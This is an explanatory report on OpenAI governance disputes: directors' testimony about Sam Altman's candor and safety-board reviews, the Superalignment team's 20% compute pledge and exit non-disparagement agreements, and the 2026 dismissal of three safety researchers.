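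### The directors' testimony on candor

Toner and McCauley both testified that they could not rely on Altman to keep them informed. Toner said she had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee him. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also sat on the board, so at least some directors must have known about ChatGPT. The complaint is that the company's insiders did not tell the outside directors.

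McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". In her deposition she confirmed that six incidents had contributed to the decision to remove him, mostly by agreeing with descriptions the lawyer supplied.

| Incident | What Altman allegedly did |
|---|---|
| The search for new directors | Dragged his feet over adding an expert in AI safety |
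| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | Told the directors that the DSB had approved all of them |
| The test in India | Failed to disclose that it had gone ahead without a DSB review |
| The release of ChatGPT | Failed to tell the board beforehand |
| Toner's place on the board | Falsely claimed McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Misreported the legal department's view on the need for a DSB review |

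Three of the six incidents concern the DSB. If the accusations are true, the directors could not depend on Altman to tell them which models it had approved. Because McCauley knew what she had said about Toner, she is a good witness that the claim in the fifth incident was false, though not necessarily that Altman made it.

In another dispute Toner described, Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 to suggest that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large for him to stay. D'Angelo's company offered Poe, a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had earlier agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if someone was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, and D'Angelo's company was not doing so. After Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave another reason, that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was causing communication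 problems inside OpenAI.

Toner suggested that Altman raise those problems with D'Angelo first, and Altman agreed. She testified that she later learned Altman had either never had the conversation or had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove an increasingly active director. Others might think Altman had a genuine concern about a competitor and handled it badly. Either way, the directors could see the mismatch only after two of them compared what Altman had told each one.

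Board members also learned indirectly that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. Investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the fund's structure, and he emailed the board to find out more. Toner said the replies showed that Altman owned the fund, although he was supposed to be a director without a financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start it, and that the arrangement was meant to be temporary.

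McCauley also said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. If that were true, a safety report could be unreliable even if Altman never touched it. But she was repeating what others had told the board, and she gave no example of a colleague altering a safety report.

### How the back channel weakened the evidence

Sutskever checked very little of the memo he sent to the directors. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through it with him and asked where he had got each claim and whether he had tried to confirm it.

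| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Someone who could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported Kwon's opinion about the DSB | Murati and her screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Material from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between them |
| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against each other | Murati | Amodei |
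| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | Lightcap |

Sutskever did not speak to Kwon, Yoon or Lightcap. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had fully believed what Murati told him. The story about Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to run, had passed through at least two people before it reached him. Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, publicly denied in 2024 that Y Combinator had fired Altman.

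The gap matters most for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever did not know whether the DSB had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. At the time he thought he knew Altman's position, but "in hindsight" he realized that his knowledge was only secondhand. A director who read the memo could easily have assumed that Sutskever had established these basic facts.

Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain people, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, two members of OpenAI's staff. He did not know whether they had done so and never discussed it with them. A memo like this can be dangerous when nobody is responsible for following it up. Sutskever could regard it as the start of an investigation while the directors treated it as the result of one.

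Having several witnesses doesn't solve this problem, because some of them relied on the same source. Murati, Sutskever and McCauley have all said that Altman misreported the legal department's view. But Sutskever heard this from Murati, and McCauley testified that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect", so on this accusation the three provide little more evidence than one witness with documents would.

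Several witnesses provide much stronger evidence when their accounts are independent. Suppose a director thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false, and that each witness is four times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. One witness raises the probability to 80%. Three independent witnesses raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If two of them are repeating what the first one told them, the probability stays at 80%.

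Murati's screenshots were better evidence than her memory alone because they preserved people's exact words, but they showed only the messages she had chosen to save and pass on. A message between Altman and Murati could not establish what Kwon had said to Altman. Kwon could have told the directors that himself.

Secrecy probably made checking harder. Anyone who asked Kwon about the conversation risked alerting Altman, and Sutskever thought Altman would then stop the discussions. Sutskever testified that the process had been rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience, but he did not give secrecy as his reason for not checking. The directors could still have included Kwon in a secret investigation by hiring an outside lawyer to interview him.

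Sutskever said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", though he had not learned any facts that changed his view of Altman. He added that secondhand knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation". He may well have been right about Altman, but the directors dismissed Altman based on a document in which Sutskever had left several important claims unchecked.

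### Why staff wanted Altman back

More than 750 employees, starting with Murati, signed a letter to the directors threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. They wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman had undermined the company and its mission.

She had given Sutskever much of the evidence against Altman, but she had not necessarily wanted the directors to act on it as they did. She testified that her criticism was "completely management related" and that she had been asking Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. The Standard reports that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She also thought their process was neither trustworthy nor transparent, and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". A person can believe both that a chief executive sometimes misleads people and that suddenly firing him would be worse.

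Murati did not take back her criticism. When a lawyer asked whether she had perceived Altman as candid with her by the fall of 2023, she replied, "Not always" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

Toner said Murati was "remarkably passive" after the removal and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in it. Employees were left with a vague accusation from directors whom many of them hardly knew, and were unaware that their chief technology officer had supplied some of the evidence for it. Keeping her role confidential protected Murati but made the directors' decision look arbitrary.

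The letter is strong evidence that employees opposed the removal, but weaker evidence that they thought Altman was honest. Campbell signed it although she worried about OpenAI's commitment to safety. She feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care about safety even less. Sutskever signed too. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Sutskever wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

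Sutskever also misjudged his colleagues, testifying that he had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal either way. He worked with them every day, so the outside directors had even less chance of predicting their reaction. Because the directors had asked only a few trusted people, they had learned very little about anyone except Altman's critics.

### Altman's answers in court

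Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reports that he attributed some of the conflict with the directors to "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". He called his removal an "incredible betrayal".

Molo asked Altman whether he always told the truth. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Altman was sure there had been some time in his life when he had not. He denied lying to advance his business interests and did not think he had misled the people he did business with. Dupré's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination* recounts that when Molo raised McCauley's claim about a culture of lying, Altman said he had not heard her testimony.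 Tech Brew reports that Altman's lawyers then filed a brief objecting to Molo's series of accusations.

These answers are too general to settle what happened over GPT-4 Turbo. None of the replies that WIRED or Wang reported includes Altman's version of his conversation with Murati. A misunderstanding could plausibly explain the dispute if Kwon had given Altman a qualified opinion. It explains the complaint about the startup fund less well, because the directors objected mainly to what Altman had left out.

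Altman also criticized the directors for "a failure in governance" that had left the people running the company with no confidence in the board. Sutskever's deposition supports part of this criticism. If the directors had put the accusations to Altman before voting, he could have answered them, and the directors could have compared his answers with Kwon's. But Sutskever had told them that Altman would suppress the inquiry if he found out about it, and they had no independent investigator to protect it.

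### The law firm's review and the verdict

After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the removal for a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the earlier board. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond.

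According to the summary, the directors' decision was not prompted by concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. This seems to conflict with McCauley's list, in which half the incidents involve the DSB. The two accounts are compatible if the directors thought Altman had misinformed people about the reviews but did not think GPT-4 Turbo or the other models were dangerous. However, a board that cannot trust what it is told about safety reviews has a safety problem, even if every model so far has been harmless.

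The review's independence is hard to judge. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. She also recalled Taylor mentioning his many connections to Altman. In court, Molo presented texts in which Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed who should join the new board. Altman replied that he had needed reassurance before returning, and that the old board had made the appointments. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question the independence of Taylor or Summers, but was too far removed from the investigation to assess it.

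OpenAI published the conclusions without the interviews or documents behind them. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that her greatest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral critic. Her complaint is still fair about GPT-4 Turbo, because the summary does not mention whether WilmerHale asked Kwon what he had told Altman.

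The trial did not settle whether Altman had been dishonest, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* explains that the verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled the question, because his case was about OpenAI's obligations as a charity.

### Which mechanisms the testimony supports

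The best-supported mechanism is that distrust led people to check what Altman told them and to use back channels. Murati compared his account with Kwon's and passed screenshots to Sutskever, who sent them to the directors in a disappearing email. Sutskever claimed in the memo that Altman's behavior was reducing productivity as well as trust at the company, though nobody has measured the loss. The checking also did some good, because it led Murati to send GPT-4 Turbo to the Deployment Safety Board.

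There is some evidence that people were working from different premises. Sutskever's account of what Altman told him and Pachocki is an example, but it concerned company management. GPT-4 Turbo could have become a more serious example if Murati had believed the lawyers had cleared it while Kwon believed they had not, but her call to Kwon prevented that.

Losing trust in Altman led at least one person to stay silent. Sutskever, a board member, wanted Altman gone, but for at least a year he saw no realistic way to remove him. He said this was because most of the directors were friendly with Altman, which suggests he stayed silent more because speaking up seemed futile than because he was afraid. Murati, by contrast, had criticized Altman to his face in 2022. Neither testified to withholding safety test results.

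McCauley's secondhand account of a dishonest culture is the only hint that staff fitted their reports to what Altman wanted.

The directors also did not mistake silence for good news, as Stafford's had. Toner took the lack of information as a sign that Altman was not helping the board do its job. By the time they removed him, the directors were, if anything, too ready to believe what they heard through the back channel.

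Murati was able to get GPT-4 Turbo reviewed largely because of her rank. She could ask the general counsel what he had said and then send the model to the DSB on her own authority. A junior researcher who heard from her manager that the lawyers had cleared a model would probably not have known whom to ask, and might have thought it insulting to check.

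## OpenAI's computing pledge and exit agreements, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI published a promise of computing power but never made clear how to calculate the amount. Its safety researchers therefore could not check the promise as easily as Murati could check what Altman had told her about the lawyers, which she could do by calling the general counsel.

OpenAI made the computing pledge in July 2023, four months before the board removed Altman. In May 2024 it disbanded the team that expected to benefit. That month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been threatening to take away the equity of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Altman said he had not known about the threat. Both disputes start from company documents, unlike most of the accusations in Sutskever's memo.

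### What 20% could mean

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Such research needs a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

OpenAI described the commitment in two ways in its announcement. Near the top, it said it was giving "this effort" 20% "of the compute we've secured to date". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI called the team its main research bet on that problem but expected many other teams to contribute.

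The words "to date" seem to limit the pledge to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but many readers understood it to be larger. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the computing power the company "has secured over the next four years", and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* said the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Leike himself left out that limit when he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

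The schedule was just as unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or small amounts for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total capacity then doubled every year.

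| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all OpenAI's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2% of the July 2023 amount for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

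Under the most generous reading, the pledge amounts to fifteen times as much computing as under the least generous. Faster company growth widens the gap, because a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the total.

On the third reading, OpenAI could give the researchers almost nothing until July 2026 and still keep its pledge by July 2027. That makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke the pledge's literal terms, but it also means that a researcher who wanted more computing power in 2023 could not use the pledge to argue for it. Employees can hold a company to its aspirational promises, as defenders of such promises say, only if they know what the company has promised.

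### The refused requests

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company set each team's budget quarterly, and this team's share was far below 20%. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned the team down.

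Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn. If the sources are right, Altman shared responsibility for the shortage with Murati, who had herself complained about his leadership.

AI companies rarely have enough chips for every team, so refusing a request is not in itself evidence of bad faith. But OpenAI had appeared to decide part of the allocation in advance by setting aside a share of its computing power for this research.

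Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never returned to work after that, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over its budget. A sixth source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Both accounts could be true, since an early shortage could have become worse. The first implies that the promise depended heavily on having a powerful advocate, while the second implies that OpenAI may never have planned to deliver a large share early on.

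### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving. In public posts on 17 May, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time.

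Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, wrote that Leike had realized management had no intention of giving his team the promised resources. Leike did not go that far in his posts, and he did not say that OpenAI had broken the 20% pledge. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but he had already made his criticism public.

Altman and Greg Brockman replied the next day, thanking Leike and writing that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as the stakes rose with each new model. They put more weight on rigorously testing models under development than on developing theories for controlling future ones. This is a legitimate position in a scientific dispute, and a company may change its research strategy. But their reply did not explain what had happened to the pledged 20%. If OpenAI had changed its mind about the pledge, it could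 have told the team and explained why.

The company told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs at OpenAI. In the summer of 2024, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed, as it had said a year earlier, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. Unlike the original pledge, this one was not limited to the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount could be much larger, but it also covered every kind of safety work. OpenAI had said in 2023 that the new team's research would be in addition to existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Under the later wording, it could count that existing work towards the 20%.

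Testimony in Musk's lawsuit confirmed that some insiders valued the Superalignment team highly, but it did not settle how much computing power the team received. Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that the team was doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2026). Rosie Campbell testified that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without the work of the Superalignment team and her own team, AGI Readiness, which studied the wider risks of highly capable AI. Piedmont Exedra reports that she learned of plans to close both teams at the end of 2024. Kahn's May 2024 article is better evidence for when the Superalignment team closed, because he wrote it within days of the closure.

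Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so the verdict did not address the computing pledge.

### Whether researchers stopped asking

Members of the Superalignment team kept asking for computing power, and Leike argued with OpenAI's leaders before he resigned. A broken promise of resources could teach employees that asking for what they need is futile, but the accounts of the team do not show this happening.

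There is better evidence that people lost trust and left. Daniel Kokotajlo, another safety researcher, told Vox that he quit because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and doubted that it could handle AGI responsibly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. Besides Leike and Sutskever, Kahn counted at least six safety researchers who had left in recent months. But Kokotajlo's complaint was about much more than computing power, and the others may have had different reasons.

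When such people leave, the company loses employees who are unusually willing to object, which may matter more than whether they stopped objecting before they left. Those who stay may also conclude from what happened to the team that arguing for long-term safety research would hurt their careers. This inference is plausible, but none of Kahn's sources described a researcher who withheld a safety concern because of the refused requests.

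The computing shortage could also have deprived executives of information without discouraging anyone from speaking, because the team had no results to report from experiments it couldn't run. The researchers published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of computing power had held back more ambitious ideas.

### The exit agreements

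Departing employees faced a different pressure. OpenAI paid many of its staff partly in equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars. The equity vested over time, and once it had vested, employees had earned it and would normally expect to keep it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* traces the exit agreements back to at least 2017 and says that OpenAI threatened to take back departing employees' vested equity, or make it impossible to sell, if they refused to sign.

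Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, on OpenAI's exit agreement. The agreement barred former staff from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that it existed. Companies often ask departing staff to protect trade secrets, but this agreement also covered criticism based on public information, and OpenAI threatened to withhold pay that people had already earned.

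The day after Piper's first article, Altman posted that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said the provision should never have been in the company's documents, and added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." OpenAI may well never have carried out the threat, but it would have had no need to if the threat persuaded everyone to sign.

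Vox then obtained documents that executives had signed. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers gave the company broad powers to take equity back or block its sale. Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, then head of personnel, had signed a letter telling a departing employee that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed a non-disparagement agreement.

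Altman's signature on the documents shows that he had the opportunity to learn about the powers and was formally responsible for them. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know, but they don't prove it, because chief executives sign many long legal documents and rely on lawyers to tell them what matters. The letter Kwon signed is harder to explain as an oversight, since it stated the condition plainly.

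Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay. If Altman and Kwon were both telling the truth, Altman learned about a serious problem from the press weeks after his own staff had found it. This would be upward distortion, though what Kwon's team told Altman during that month is not public.

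### The reversal

OpenAI reversed the policy within about a week of the first Vox article. It promised never to cancel vested equity and released former employees from non-disparagement agreements that bound only them. Agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticize each other could remain in force.

*OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Bloomberg had confirmed the release but questions whether every former employee received the message. Anyone OpenAI had left out would still have been bound to secrecy and could not safely have complained. The idea that OpenAI deliberately skipped prominent safety researchers was speculation, and at least one former alignment researcher, Jacob Hilton, said publicly on 24 May that the company had released him.

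Hilton also gave the most direct evidence of how the threat worked, writing that he had signed the agreement when he left about a year earlier "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Kokotajlo had refused to sign, though he expected to lose his equity. According to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, Cullen O'Keefe, another former employee, said he had no such obligation to OpenAI. Statements like his let outsiders distinguish people who were free to criticize the company from people whose silence revealed nothing.

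### What a secret promise of silence conceals

Former employees can be an important check on what a company says about itself, because they know how it works and no longer depend on it for a salary. Suppose five people leave over a safety concern and each independently has a 40% chance of saying so in public. The chance that at least one of them speaks is about 92%. If an agreement cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to about 23%. An outsider who does not know about the agreement will be too reassured when nobody speaks.

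The agreements also made it harder to assess what people did say. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of them saw the refused requests themselves rather than hearing about them from colleagues. OpenAI's executives, who could have corrected any errors, did not comment.

None of this shows that the agreements suppressed a particular safety finding. Hilton explained why he signed, but did not say that he would otherwise have criticized OpenAI. Former staff may also stay quiet because they are loyal to friends, worried about future employers, or satisfied with the company. The agreements' effect on the board is even less clear. A former researcher contacted by a director might have wondered whether an honest answer would count as disparagement, but there is no testimony that this happened.

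The June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* offers some evidence of what people would say once they were free to speak. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that staff were among the few people able to hold AI companies to account while governments lacked effective oversight. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered too little protection, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them broke no law.

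They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline for employees.

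The letter appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI released Hilton from his agreement. The timing fits the idea that the agreements had held back criticism, but the publicity in May might have prompted a letter anyway. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, although the company had by then promised not to take away anyone's vested equity. They could still lose their jobs, and perhaps they did not yet believe the promise.

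## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Neither side has published the documents that could prove its case, so the researchers' former colleagues have had to guess what they can safely say.

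### From the investigation to the lawmakers' letter

Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a security incident at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI let two outside groups examine its records of the incident: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published its findings in late August, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators wider access to the company.

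The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), the newspaper at first named nobody, then identified the three researchers, citing anonymous sources. The researchers say they did not give the story to the press.

On 7 October a research leader at OpenAI sent staff a memo about the dispute. The next day Korbak, Wang and Balesni posted a letter on X titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It addressed the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group that reviews models before release, and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October.

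More details came out later that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

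On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

The first three rows of the table rely on the researchers' own accounts of what OpenAI told them.

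| Audience | What OpenAI reportedly said |
|---|---|
| Korbak, in person | It was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR |
| Balesni, in an exit call | It no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email |
| The Wall Street Journal, 1 October | The three had broken policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" |
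| Staff, 7 October | OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns |
| The public, 9 October | The three had broken clear policies, and the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out |
| NPR and Fortune, 9 October | The three had broken the rules more than once |

Korbak gave the most detailed account of a dismissal. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety called Korbak into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak says OpenAI did not tell him which messages to METR were the problem and put nothing in writing.

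In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI maintains that all three researchers broke its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes OpenAI publicly calling their conduct a "significant breach of trust".

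The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. In the memo to staff, the research leader also "strongly" endorsed these recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo came a day before the letter appeared on X, but the three had apparently already emailed the letter to the company.

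### Where the accounts conflict

The three do not deny the basic conduct they say OpenAI held against them. Korbak talked to METR, which he says was his job. Balesni gave outsiders materials about preserving the ability to monitor AI models, after removing what he considered sensitive. Wang opened a sensitive email meant for an executive. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove the access, and that she opened the email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

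The dispute is largely about what the rules allowed. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can have a clear rule against sending out model designs but no settled rule on how much its technical contact may tell an investigator.

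Balesni's defense also depends on judgment, because OpenAI may have considered some of the details he left in sensitive. But he says he checked with his managers throughout and coordinated the work with board members and top executives. If so, several people still at the company should be able to confirm it.

It is less clear that OpenAI gave different audiences incompatible reasons. Korbak says he heard only about METR, while Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. A company can truthfully give an employee one reason and reporters a more general one. In NPR's paraphrase, OpenAI said the misconduct "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which does not rule out Korbak's account. A denial that METR had anything to do with his dismissal would have contradicted it.

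Nobody has publicly established how many leaks OpenAI suspected. Korbak says the company complained about METR, but the later reports concern Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The three researchers also deny being the source for an article in The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard a rumor that they had shared a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never asked them about it.

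The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would want messages to disappear, but so would many people who routinely protect their privacy. Ilya Sutskever sent his 2023 memo to OpenAI's directors by disappearing email because he feared a leak. Suppose 90% of leakers in this field use disappearing messages, and so do 60% of non-leakers. If an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that someone is a leaker, learning that the person uses disappearing messages should raise that estimate to only about 27%. The setting may also have erased messages that could have cleared the three researchers.

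OpenAI had reason to be strict about security. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest is not evidence against the three researchers, but it may have made managers less tolerant of informal contacts. If it did, managers needed to tell staff before dismissing anyone for such contacts.

### Why a company might withhold its reasons

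California law generally lets employers dismiss people without giving a reason. An employer that publicly makes a specific accusation it cannot prove also risks a defamation suit. A full explanation could identify colleagues who gave evidence or reveal private messages. If the case involved model designs, describing exactly what leaked could spread it further. OpenAI did not name the three in its first statement. It used their first names only after they had gone public, in the post that CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes.

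These concerns do much less to explain why OpenAI would refuse to give the three researchers written reasons for their dismissal. Telling Korbak which of his messages broke which rule would not violate his privacy. The most likely innocent explanation is that OpenAI feared litigation, because it would have to defend any written reason in court. It was also facing an investigative subpoena from California's attorney general over cybersecurity incidents, so its lawyers had another reason to be careful about what it wrote.

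Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns. He predicted that it would not, because the dismissals were "pretextual". But a company with a sound case and cautious lawyers might also stay silent, so not receiving a letter would not show that he was right.

The three, whom the House Democrats called "apparent whistleblowers", may have little legal protection even if they acted out of concern for safety. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that California law protects employees who report concerns inside the company or to the government, but not those who disclose information to private groups or the press. He had no firm opinion on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because he did not know what they had shared. If he is right about the law, researchers who want to consult METR depend on OpenAI's permission and need to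 know exactly what it covers.

### How unexplained dismissals can silence others

Suppose 100 researchers at a company regularly talk to outside safety groups, and the company dismisses one of them for sending out a confidential design. If the company explains why, the other 99 know they can continue these conversations as long as they don't share confidential designs. Without an explanation, each of them has to guess whether the conversations themselves were the offense.

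One of the 99 might think there is a 50% chance of that and, if it is true, a one-in-ten chance that she will lose her own job within a year. Her overall risk is then 5%. She would bear that risk alone, while the benefits of a better safety test would go mostly to other people. She could sensibly stop calling METR, but then she would never find out whether the calls were safe, as with other untested beliefs about the danger of speaking up.

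This can happen even if the company had excellent grounds for the dismissal. It is also likely to affect the most careful people most, since people who pay little attention to the rules will seldom wonder where they lie. Korbak and colleagues made a similar point when they wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

OpenAI's assurance about raising concerns only partly removes the uncertainty. A researcher could believe it completely and still not know whether asking METR for a second opinion counts as raising a concern or mishandling information. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside groups. With clear written rules, she would know what she can do, and OpenAI would not have to reveal anything about the dismissals.

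### Whether staff still speak up

The most direct evidence of fear is in the researchers' letter. They wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they had before. Wang added on X that staff were hearing vague rumors meant to discredit the three. All three had worked at OpenAI until a week earlier and were well placed to hear from friends there. But they were also defending their reputations, and they did not identify any frightened colleague or say how many there were. Naming one would have exposed that person to the danger they described.

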